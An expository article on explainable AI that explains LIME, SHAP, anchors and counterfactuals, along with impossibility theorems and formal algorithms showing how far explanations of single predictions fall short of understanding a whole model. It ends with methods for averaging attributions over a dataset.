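# Why explanations of single predictions do not add up to an understanding of the whole model

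## What a local explanation covers and what understanding the whole model requires

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make complicated models intelligible to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. A bank may score loan applications with a model made of several hundred decision trees, which nobody can read the way they would read a short formula. Since the mid-2010s, much of the field has worked on the smaller task of explaining one output at a time, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. The methods for doing this are now standard tools, and people regularly draw conclusions about what the model does in general from a number of explained cases. How well the cases support those conclusions depends first on how much an explanation of one case reveals about all the others.

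Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d feature values such as income and age, and returns an output f(x), which may be a number or a label such as "refuse". Sarpong and Commey (2026) assume nothing further about the model's structure in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of the field, so it could be a deep neural network or a collection of decision trees.

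A *local explanation* describes why a model gave its output for one input, and a *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over all the inputs it is meant for. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines both terms mathematically, treating an explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces the original model's outputs with small error over some region. For a global explanation, the region is the part of the input space on which people intend to use the original model. For a local one, it is a ball containing every input within a distance r of the explained input. The definition does not specify r, which determines the explanation's *scope*, the set of inputs for which it holds. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish more loosely between explaining individual predictions and explaining behaviour across a whole dataset.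 Their wording is safer because one of the most popular local methods is not limited to inputs within a ball.

*Global understanding*, by contrast, is a person's ability to say how the model behaves on unseen inputs and where that account stops holding. A printout of ten thousand rules might be a perfect global explanation and still leave its reader with no global understanding.

### How four methods explain one prediction

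Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box around one input. For a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words and runs the black box f on each copy to get a score. It gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²). It then picks a handful of words and fits a linear model g to the scores, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors (f(z) − g(z))². These coefficients are the explanation, and each one estimates roughly how much removing its word would shift the output for texts near the original. The width σ determines how far this neighbourhood extends, but the reader of the explanation normally never sees it.

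A single LIME explanation can help someone find a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one post gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The explanation gave reason to suspect a problem, but the count over the training set shows that the problem is general.

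Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players: line the players up in every possible order, note how much each one adds on arrival, and average. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. The rule needs a payoff for incomplete teams as well, that is, an output for the case where only the features in some set S have arrived. The usual choice is to hold the features in S at their values in x, fill in the remaining features R with values drawn from the data, and average what the model returns:

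v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) )

The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ(x) = Σ_S ( s! (d − s − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The values for all features add up to f(x) − E(f(X)), the gap between this prediction and the average one. (Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) with a conditional expectation, which draws the missing features only from cases that match x on S, and moved to the simpler version by assuming independent features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only under that assumption.)

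SHAP is local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but the averages in its formula run over the whole dataset. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that the SHAP values at an input depend on the model's mean output and on its outputs at all inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) give a counterintuitive example in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. Their model returns 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, so only the sign of x₁ matters. With x₂ fixed at 2 and independent standard normal features, the SHAP value of x₁ is 3.75 for every positive x₁, whether it is 0.01 or 3, and −3.75 for every negative x₁, although one would expect a local explanation to give x₁ more weight near zero, where the output changes. LIME's version for tabular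 data also draws its samples from the whole population, and its attributions were equally flat.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) calls this "global dependence" and treats it as a defect, because two models that behave identically around an input can receive quite different attributions there. An average over many inputs does not describe any one of them, so global dependence is less of an advantage than it might seem to someone who hopes to learn about the whole model.

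Anchors do make such a claim. An anchor is an if-then rule that the explained input satisfies and under which the model's prediction rarely changes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) requires that a random input satisfying the rule receive the same prediction as the explained input with probability at least τ, which is set to 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples inputs that satisfy the candidate rules and keeps the candidate whose predictions agree most often with the original. It stops once the agreement exceeds τ with high confidence. Among rules that pass, it prefers those with the largest *coverage*, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. For a model that predicts income from census data, one anchor is "if a person has no capital gain or loss and has never married, predict an income of at most $50,000."

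The same three researchers had come to see LIME's vague scope as a weakness. Their example is a sentiment model that reads "not bad" as praise. LIME rightly gives "not" a positive weight in that sentence, but a reader who applies the weight to a sentence with "not good" will be misled. An anchor on "not" and "bad" avoids this mistake because it applies only to texts that contain both words. It gives no information about other texts, however, and up to one in twenty of the texts it covers may still get the other label. That figure is also based on artificial variations sampled by the method, which may not resemble the texts the model will be used on. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a close relative of the anchor, a set of features such that inputs agreeing with x on them probably get the same label. In its loan example, knowing an applicant's income settles the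 decision almost regardless of age, but this holds only for applicants with that same income and gives no information about those with other incomes.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that receives a different prediction: had your income been somewhat higher and all else equal, the model would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds one by holding the model fixed and searching for an input x′ that minimises

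λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures distance, adding up the change in each feature after dividing it by that feature's typical spread. The search raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals, all of them valid. What a counterfactual asserts about other inputs is very little, namely the model's output at one of them. If it really is the closest input with a different prediction, it also says that everything closer keeps the original prediction, but practical search algorithms do not guarantee this. Nor does a feature's absence from a counterfactual show that the model ignores it. In the paper's example, a network that predicts law students' grades, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not.

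### Two models with the same explanation

A local explanation can leave much about a model undetermined, as a small example shows. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Model A outputs their product, x₁·x₂, and Model B outputs their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2.

Both models output 1 at the input (1, 1). In model A, knowing x₁ alone does not change the expected output, because x₂ is equally likely to make the product positive or negative. Therefore, if x₁ is revealed first, it contributes 0. If it is revealed second, it completes the product and contributes 1, so its average contribution is 0.5. In model B, x₁ contributes 0.5 in either order. The same calculation at the other inputs gives the full table.

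| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output of A | SHAP values, A | Output of B | SHAP values, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) |

The two models make the same prediction with the same attributions at (1, 1), but they make opposite predictions at (−1, −1). Someone who has seen only the first row cannot know which model produced it, and so cannot know what the model will predict when both features change sign.

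The first row does narrow down the model, however. Let a, b and c be the unknown outputs at (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). For an output of 1 with attributions (0.5, 0.5), the SHAP formula gives a = b and c = −1 − 2a, so the explanation reduces three unknowns to one. But if outputs must lie between −1 and 1, a can still be anything from −1 to 0, and c anything from 1 to −1, the full range. Models A and B are the two extremes. If a counterfactual also shows that changing x₁ to −1 lowers the output to −1, then b = −1, which determines a and c and so all of model A. This works because there are only four possible inputs; thirty such features would give more than a billion.

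Model A consists entirely of an *interaction*, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, while model B has no interaction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) proves that SHAP, in the version used here, divides every interaction equally among the features involved and adds each share to that feature's own effect. The two parts can't be recovered from the total, and they can even cancel. For the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with standardised features correlated at 0.3, the SHAP value of x₁ at the input (1, −0.7) is zero, because x₁ alone contributes 0.4 and its half of the interaction contributes −0.4.

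To solve this problem, Hiabu and colleagues report each interaction as a separate term that depends only on the features involved. Model A then has the term x₁·x₂, and model B has the terms x₁/2 and x₂/2, so the two are easy to tell apart. They conclude that a local explanation which lists all interactions is already a global one. However, the number of possible terms doubles with every added feature, so the method is practical only for models whose interactions involve few features at a time.

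### Understanding a decision and understanding a model

Someone shown the first row of the table could fairly claim to know why the model returned 1, but it is less clear whether they understand the decision. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that understanding a decision and understanding the model that made it are more closely related than the usual separation between them suggests. In Páez's example, a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are to blame for global warming knows why the earth is warming. But they can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity ceased, or after an eruption the size of Krakatoa, because answering takes some grasp of the atmosphere as a system. Páez infers that understanding why something happened is a local form of understanding the system behind it. Applied to machine learning,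 this means that nobody understands a decision without some understanding of the model. In Páez's view, changing a few inputs and watching the output is no substitute, since generalisations formed that way have "a very weak inductive base".

If this is right, then trying to understand many decisions first and the model afterwards gets the order at least partly wrong, because understanding each decision would already require some understanding of the model. One response is to aim for something less than understanding. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends counterfactuals because people can use them without knowing anything about the model's internal logic, and a refused applicant who learns what to change has gained something useful. Páez could accept all of this and still not call it understanding.

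Global understanding as defined above is also less demanding than what Páez wants, which is a grasp of how the model's parts depend on one another. Páez regards mere knowledge of which inputs go with which outputs as a thinner, "functional" kind of understanding. The definition used here covers only the model's behaviour, so researchers can test for it by giving a person a new input and asking what the model will do with it. A method that doesn't enable people to pass this test is unlikely to give them the understanding Páez wants.

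### Where the passage to the whole can fail

Local explanations must meet three conditions for a person to understand the whole model from them. First, they must contain enough information. The first row of the table does not, because it leaves the output at (−1, −1) undetermined. Collecting more explanations helps in so small a case, but Günther and colleagues prove that for sufficiently unrestricted kinds of model, any finite number of explanations can leave the same gap.

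Next, someone has to condense the explanations, since nobody reads thousands of them. The explanations for all four rows together distinguish the models, because the two attributions always share a sign in A, while in B each follows its own feature. But the most common summary, the mean absolute value per feature, is 0.5 for both features in both models, so it loses this difference.

The reader must also draw the right conclusion from the explanations. Given (0.5, 0.5) at (1, 1), it is natural to conclude that a higher value of either feature raises the output. That is true for model B but false half the time for model A, even though the explanation was *faithful*, meaning it accurately described what the model did at the explained input. The reader may not notice the mistake, because people are known to overestimate how well they understand a mechanism. Missing information and mistaken conclusions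 need different remedies. A clearer chart cannot restore information that the explanations never contained, and a richer set of explanations is of little use to a reader who generalizes too far from each one.

Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether explanations of single predictions can lead to an understanding of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that an explanation faithful to the model near one input need not be faithful elsewhere, but they also proposed using a small set of well-chosen explained cases to gain "a global understanding". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) holds that local attributions make possible a global understanding of important features, though knowing which features matter is not the same as knowing how the model uses them. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*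 (2026) tells engineers that averaging the results of most local methods over the data gives insight into general behaviour. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* objected in 2017 that a local approximation may be arbitrarily bad for other inputs, and expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions would. Explaining a single prediction may not even be easier than explaining the whole model. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* reports that, for one kind of data distribution, a greedy algorithm for choosing the features that explain the whole model is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the best possible result, while no such guarantee is possible for explaining one input. Günther and colleagues go furthest, conjecturing that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if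 it was simple to begin with, and they have proved a version of this for tabular data.

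## Proofs: what explanations at single inputs can rule out

Whether the conjecture of Günther and colleagues is true depends on what counts as a useful explanation. They require only that an explanation reveal something about the model's behaviour that the prediction alone did not. They prove that the common kinds of explanation do not meet even this requirement when the model could be arbitrarily complicated.

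### What an explanation adds to the prediction

Anyone who receives an explanation already has some background knowledge, for instance that the model is a decision tree. Günther and colleagues represent this knowledge as a class F, which contains every model the recipient considers possible. Learning the prediction at the input x removes the models that output something else there and leaves

F_predict = { g in F : g(x) = f(x) }

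Learning the explanation as well leaves

F_explain = { g in F : g(x) = f(x), and the explanation also holds for g at x }

Almost any explanation makes the second set smaller than the first, but the difference may not matter. Suppose the model is a decision tree of depth 3 and the explanation is the gradient, the list of slopes of the output in each feature. A tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every input. Learning that it is zero at x rules out the trees that split exactly at x. But for each of those trees, moving the split slightly to one side gives another tree that almost certainly makes the same predictions on a random sample.

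The definition therefore compares the outputs that models in F_predict and F_explain can produce on the same n random inputs. Each set has a collection of all the lists of outputs that its models could produce on those inputs. The explanation is *informative* if, with probability above zero, the collection for F_explain is smaller than the one for F_predict. It is uninformative if the two collections are the same with probability 1. A method is fully uninformative for a class if its explanations are uninformative for every model in the class, practically every explained input and every n.

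An explanation passes this test even if it restricts the model's behaviour only in a tiny region around x, as long as the region has nonzero probability. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction fails, even though it is perfectly faithful, because it rules out nothing. Background knowledge can also make an explanation pass or fail. For example, a gradient adds nothing for someone who already knows that the model is linear with all slopes equal to 1.

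### Results for rich and restricted classes

The theorems follow the same pattern for all four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative if the model could be any | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable function, even with bounded slopes; polynomial | a function with bounded slopes that change at a bounded rate; a polynomial of bounded degree and coefficients |
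| SHAP | decision tree; sum of one-feature decision trees | a decision tree of depth at most K |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | decision tree | a decision tree of depth at most K |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | decision tree; continuous function; differentiable function | a decision tree of depth at most K |

The second SHAP entry is surprising because sums of one-feature functions are the best case for SHAP. With no interactions to divide up, a feature's SHAP value is exactly its contribution at its current value minus its average contribution. But if the one-feature trees can be arbitrarily deep, the contribution of an income of 40,000 does not constrain the contribution of an income of 40,001.

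Each negative proof starts with an arbitrary model g that agrees with the real model f on the prediction being explained. The next step is to construct another model that has the outputs of g on a random sample but the explanation of f. For gradients of differentiable functions, it is enough to change g near the input x. Some small ball around x contains none of the sample. The new model equals f near the centre of the ball and g outside it, with a smooth transition between them, so it has the gradient of f at x and the outputs of g on the whole sample. Since this works for every g, the gradient has excluded nothing. The construction works even if the recipient knows that the model is linear apart from wiggles too small to notice, because a wiggle can give the model any slope at a single point. It fails if the slopes can change only at a limited rate, because the gradient at x then constrains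 the model throughout a neighbourhood.

SHAP values depend on more of the input space, so they need a different construction. Apart from the mean output, they depend only on inputs that share a feature value with x, and if the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains one. So one can start from f and change its output to that of g in a tiny box around each sample point. This shifts the mean slightly, and a small change to the output in a spare rectangle shifts it back. The result has the SHAP values of f at x and the predictions of g on the sample. But this takes many small boxes, and a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. Fitting the sample can use up all of them, leaving none to correct the mean, which is why SHAP is informative for trees of bounded depth.

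An imperfect anchor fails because it permits exceptions, which at a precision of 0.95 can make up 5% of the rule's region by probability. Boxes with a much smaller total probability can contain any finite set of sample points, so the model can assign those points any labels.

The perfect anchor (precision exactly 1) and the closest counterfactual are exceptions to the negative results, because each determines the label throughout a region of positive probability. In practice, however, sampling can show that an anchor's precision is high but not that it is exactly 1, and search algorithms may miss the closest counterfactual. Finding the closest counterfactual by changing one feature at a time is also not enough, because it determines the labels only along a few lines through x, which a random sample almost surely misses.

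### Any finite number of explanations

Suppose the recipient gets more than one explanation, with predictions and explanations at m randomly chosen inputs. F_predict now contains the models that match all m predictions, and F_explain contains those for which all m explanations also hold. Günther and colleagues prove that every negative result in the table remains true for any finite m, provided, for anchors, that their regions do not overlap. In these cases, a thousand explanations with their predictions exclude no more behaviour on a random sample than the thousand predictions alone.

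The proof changes little for m inputs, because each patch can be arbitrarily small. For gradients, one draws m balls that do not touch. For SHAP, the inputs that share a feature value with any of the m explained inputs still have probability zero.

Overlapping anchors are different because two imperfect ones can together imply a rule with no exceptions. Suppose an anchor covers 10,000 applicants and predicts refusal with a precision of exactly 95%, so the model approves 500 of them. A second anchor lies inside the first, covers 625 applicants and predicts approval with a precision of exactly 80%, so the model approves 500 of those. These must be the same 500 applicants, so the model refuses all of the other 9,375 in the first anchor. This inference works only if the precisions are exact rather than estimated.

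### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns what follows from the explanations with certainty. By that standard, nothing about other inputs follows from ordinary predictions either, since a class with trees of every depth contains trees that match any million predictions and differ arbitrarily elsewhere. Testing a model on samples is still justified. If 300 randomly drawn inputs all follow some pattern, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs break it, whatever the model, because the inputs were drawn at random. Günther and colleagues leave arguments of this kind to future research, so their theorem does not count against checking a generalisation on held-out data. Such a check limits how often the pattern fails, but global understanding also requires knowing on which inputs it fails.

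The theorem also assumes that the data have a probability density, which rules out features such as sex or number of children. This matters most for SHAP, where the proof relies on random inputs never sharing a feature value with the explained input. In many real tables, nearly every row violates this assumption. In the earlier example with four possible inputs, a single SHAP explanation reduced three unknown outputs to one. Dependence between features can instead make SHAP less informative. For step functions on a known grid, SHAP is informative if the data fill the square. If the two features are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal, SHAP is fully uninformative once the recipient knows the mean output. The SHAP values then depend on combinations of features that never occur, and changing the outputs there affects no real case. The proofs cover only tabular data, so the question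 remains open for text and language models.

Trained models may well be simpler than the worst member of their class, but F represents what the recipient knows, so a model's simplicity helps only a recipient who has been told about it. One remedy is to supply this information with the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative, even for functions known only to have bounded slopes, if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The radius and the limit in effect state the explanation's scope.

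The positive results are weaker than they look because "informative" is a yes-or-no property. For trees of bounded depth, the proof constructs samples that force the tree to use every leaf, and a tree of depth 20 can have more than a million. An explanation that excludes something only on samples like these would count as informative but be of little use. How much information explanations carry is still an open question. Günther and colleagues still see some value in uninformative explanations, which can suggest what to investigate when debugging a model. The word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier was such a clue, and a count over the training data confirmed it.

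### Whether an attribution gives the direction of an effect

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is unsafe to infer from an applicant's positive SHAP value for income that a higher income would raise the model's output for that applicant. So even if a random sample has established that nearly all applicants have a positive SHAP value for income, it is unsafe to conclude that a higher income would raise the output for nearly all of them.

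Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope with respect to a feature along the straight line from a reference input to x, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature.

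The user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value, and has to choose between two possibilities, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Any rule for choosing has a *specificity*, its probability of being right in the worst case among models with the first behaviour, and a *sensitivity*, the same for the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Always choosing the first gives 1 and 0. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better than this kind of guessing:

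specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A model with a single feature shows why. Completeness requires its attribution to be f(x) − E(f(X)), and neither term depends on the slope at x. One can change a model that rises near x so that it falls there, then restore the average by changing the output further away. In general, for every local behaviour and every attribution there is a model that has both. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, nor does an attribution of zero imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues note that this could matter for a study of eligibility criteria in cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

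The theorem has two conditions. Some of the reference data must lie outside the δ-neighbourhood, so that the model's behaviour there can compensate for its behaviour near x. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with a piecewise linear function elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Limiting how steep the model can be does not avoid the result. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their attributions do recover the model's behaviour.

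The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examine the average case. They take simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the prediction at x = 1. For a range of reference distributions, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. At 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular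 networks were quite simple. If so, that simplicity helped the methods that use only the model's behavior near x but did little for SHAP, which is evidence against the view that the theory is too pessimistic about real models.

The success of plain gradients is compatible with the result that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, because the gradient describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. How small the change has to be depends on the model, and the recipient cannot know this without a limit on how fast the slopes vary.

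Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times. Suppose someone wants to know whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output. If the output can change no faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing the pixels by up to 5% changes the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works better for a narrow question than for a survey of the whole model.

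### Computing a global explanation directly

These theorems concern what people can infer from explanations they already have. Researchers on formal explanations study how long a computer with full access to the model needs to find an explanation with a mathematical guarantee. Their basic notion is the *sufficient reason*, a set of features such that the prediction stays the same as long as they keep their values in x, whatever values the other features take. With discrete features, this amounts to a perfect anchor. A set of features is a *contrastive reason* if changing their values can change the prediction. A set is globally sufficient if it is a sufficient reason at every input.

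Local explanations do add up in this case. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove that when the local contrastive reasons are taken from every input, the smallest set of features that overlaps with each of them is also the smallest globally sufficient set. Suppose a model approves a loan if income is high and debt is low, and ignores the applicant's address. For someone with high income and high debt, the contrastive reason is debt, because changing it reverses the decision. For someone with low income and low debt, it is income. For someone with low income and high debt, it is both together, since both must change. The smallest set that overlaps with all of these is income and debt, the two features the model uses.

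But this requires exact and complete reasons at every possible input. The resulting set contains every feature that affects any prediction, which may be all the features in a large model.

Whether local explanations are easier to compute than global ones depends on the type of model. They are easier for linear models. At a given input, one can rank the features by how far each could move the score and keep the largest until the rest cannot overturn the prediction. Finding the smallest globally sufficient set is harder, because even a feature with a tiny weight matters if some input lies close enough to the threshold. Bassan and colleagues find the reverse for decision trees and neural networks. For trees, an efficient algorithm finds the smallest global set, but finding the smallest local one is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

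Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the requirement of certainty. They score a set S at an input x by the probability that a random input z gets the same label as x, given that the two agree on S:

v(S, x) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S )

The global score v(S) is the average of v(S, x) over random inputs x. The task is to find a small set whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

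A local score can fall when more features are fixed. Suppose a model approves everyone except self-employed applicants without a guarantor, and that half of all applicants are self-employed and half, independently, have a guarantor. The model approves a self-employed applicant with a guarantor. With no features fixed, a random applicant gets the same decision as this one with probability 0.75. Fixing "self-employed" lowers the probability to 0.5, and fixing both features raises it to 1. The global score for the same sets of features goes from 0.625 to 0.75 to 1, and it can never fall as features are added. In a group where the model approves a share p, two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits groups into smaller ones, which cannot lower the average of this probability.

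This makes simple algorithms reliable for the global problem. One can start with all the features and repeatedly remove the one that lowers the score least, stopping when any further removal would push the score below the threshold. The remaining set is minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it meets the threshold. This procedure takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model if one computes the probabilities from a fixed dataset. The local version of the problem is NP-hard for decision trees with independent features, and for neural networks and tree ensembles when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

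Finding the smallest possible set is harder. For the global set, an algorithm that adds the most helpful feature at each step is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the smallest size, given a fixed dataset and independent features. Bassan and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no such guarantee is possible for a single input, even when the dataset contains only one point.

The global score v(S) is defined as the average of the local scores, but all the local scores must be for the same set of features. Local methods normally choose a different set for each input, and choosing a good set is the computationally hard part. To find which features determine the model's predictions overall, it is better to search for one set directly than to find thousands and merge them. That set may not be unique, because for some models the number of minimal sets grows exponentially with the number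 of features.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* argues that a fixed dataset represents the input space poorly. With 20 yes-or-no features, 1,000 rows cover less than 0.1% of the possible combinations, so a set of features that accounts for the model's behaviour on those rows may miss interactions that appear only elsewhere. Adding one feature at a time can also miss interactions, because a feature may be useless without others. The paper instead proposes an algorithm that queries the model at inputs the algorithm chooses. It writes the model as a sum of terms, each involving certain features, and finds the large ones. A set's score depends only on the total squared size of the terms that involve only features in the set, so the algorithm can discard features that appear only in small terms and compare all the sets that remain. With high probability, the chosen set's score is within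 a chosen margin of the best score for a set of its size.

One test used an artificial model built to mislead the step-by-step method. When a distractor feature equals 1, the model's output is always the same. Otherwise, the output depends on whether the number of ones among several other features is odd or even. Only the distractor helps on its own, so the step-by-step method picked it first, and it made no further progress in 28 of the 30 runs with sets of three or more features. The new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. This supports the point about interactions more than the one about sparse data, because the step-by-step method was given 5,000 fresh inputs for every candidate feature.

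On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the new algorithm did only slightly better than the step-by-step method. It found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the step-by-step method, whose error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. With five features, the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes on the datasets for which the paper reports times, while the step-by-step method took less than a second. The new guarantee also assumes that features are independent, so it gives weight to combinations that may never occur, such as a retired 20-year-old. Using a fixed dataset avoids this but ignores combinations that have yet to appear.

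Even the best set of features can give only a limited account of a model. For one of the networks, which predicts credit risk, the best three features are the status of the applicant's checking account, the length of the loan and the amount of savings, each reduced to a yes-or-no test. Two random applicants who agree on all three get the same prediction about 75% of the time. The set does not show whether a long loan counts for or against the applicant.

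## Averaging attributions over a dataset

The most common way to turn local explanations into a global one is to compute attributions for many inputs and average them feature by feature, which is much simpler than these algorithms. This gives an *aggregate attribution*, one score per feature, usually presented as a ranking. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten scientific papers from 2022 to 2024 that use such scores, on subjects including drinking water and dementia. What you can learn about the model from a ranking depends on which kind of average was used, and every kind loses some of the information in the attributions.

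### From many attributions to one score

The simplest aggregate for feature i is the signed mean over n inputs x:

(1/n) Σₓ φᵢ(x)

For SHAP with independent features, the signed mean over the whole data distribution is zero for every feature of every model. SHAP measures contributions against the average prediction, so a feature's positive and negative contributions balance out. The signed mean is more useful with a different point of comparison. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) replaces one channel of a recording with a fixed reference series and measures how much the output changes. It keeps only the channels that score high on both the size of the signed mean and the mean of the absolute values. Classifiers retrained on the remaining 10 to 20% of the data were about as accurate as classifiers trained on all of it.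 But a rule like this can discard a feature that affects the output only through an interaction, because its attributions may be positive as often as negative.

The usual choice for SHAP is the mean absolute value:

(1/n) Σₓ |φᵢ(x)|

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) names the mean absolute attribution and the mean squared attribution as the two most common global scores. The mean square gives more weight to large attributions.

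For text, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a different score when they introduced LIME. If w(x) is the LIME weight of a word in text x, the word's global importance is

√( Σₓ |w(x)| )

The square root does not affect the ranking. In a table where every feature has an attribution in every row, this score ranks the features in the same order as the mean absolute value. In text, however, most words are absent from most texts, so the sum favours common words. A word with a weight of 0.01 in 900 texts scores 3, while a word with a weight of 0.5 in eight texts scores 2.

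Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tried two alternatives. The first divides the sum of |w(x)| by the number of texts in which the word has a nonzero weight, which gives 0.01 and 0.5 in the example. Its weakness is that a word may be decisive for one class and irrelevant in texts of other classes, which pull its average down. The second alternative therefore takes classes into account. For each class c, it computes the word's importance using only the texts that the model assigns to c, and divides by the total over all classes to get a share p_c. The entropy of these shares,

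H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

is low if the word matters mainly in one class and high if it matters equally in all of them. The final score is

(1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) · √( Σₓ |w(x)| )

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. A word that is spread as evenly as possible scores zero, however common it is.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the three scores on two neural networks. One classified sentences as positive or negative with 85% accuracy, using a dataset of 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews. The other assigned posts to 20 newsgroups with about 75% accuracy. They explained the networks' predictions on held-out texts with LIME and derived all three rankings from the same explanations. For each ranking, they then deleted words from each text in ranked order, up to 20 from a sentence and 50 from a post, and recorded how far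 the probability of the originally predicted class fell.

Deleting words by LIME's own score did only slightly better than deleting them at random, and its first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives produced a much steeper early drop. The plain average was slightly ahead on sentiment, and the class-sensitive score was ahead on newsgroups, where a word can matter for one of the 20 classes. LIME's top words for the newsgroups included punctuation marks and common words that ranked highly for several classes.

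Since the explanations were the same, the difference comes from the averaging alone. But the test only measures whether the top words affect the prediction. A person could know that without being able to say which direction a word shifts the prediction or what happens when two of the words occur together. Deleting dozens of words also produces texts unlike those the networks were trained on.

### What the scores leave out

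Models A and B from the earlier example output x₁·x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, but averaging their SHAP values does not distinguish them. In both models, each feature's SHAP value is 0.5 for half of the inputs and −0.5 for the other half, so every feature has a mean absolute value of 0.5, a signed mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.25. These averages use exact attributions for all four possible inputs, so neither more data nor better estimates would help.

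The models differ in how an attribution's sign relates to the feature values. Averaging the attributions separately from the inputs loses this relationship, which hides both the direction of each effect and the interaction.

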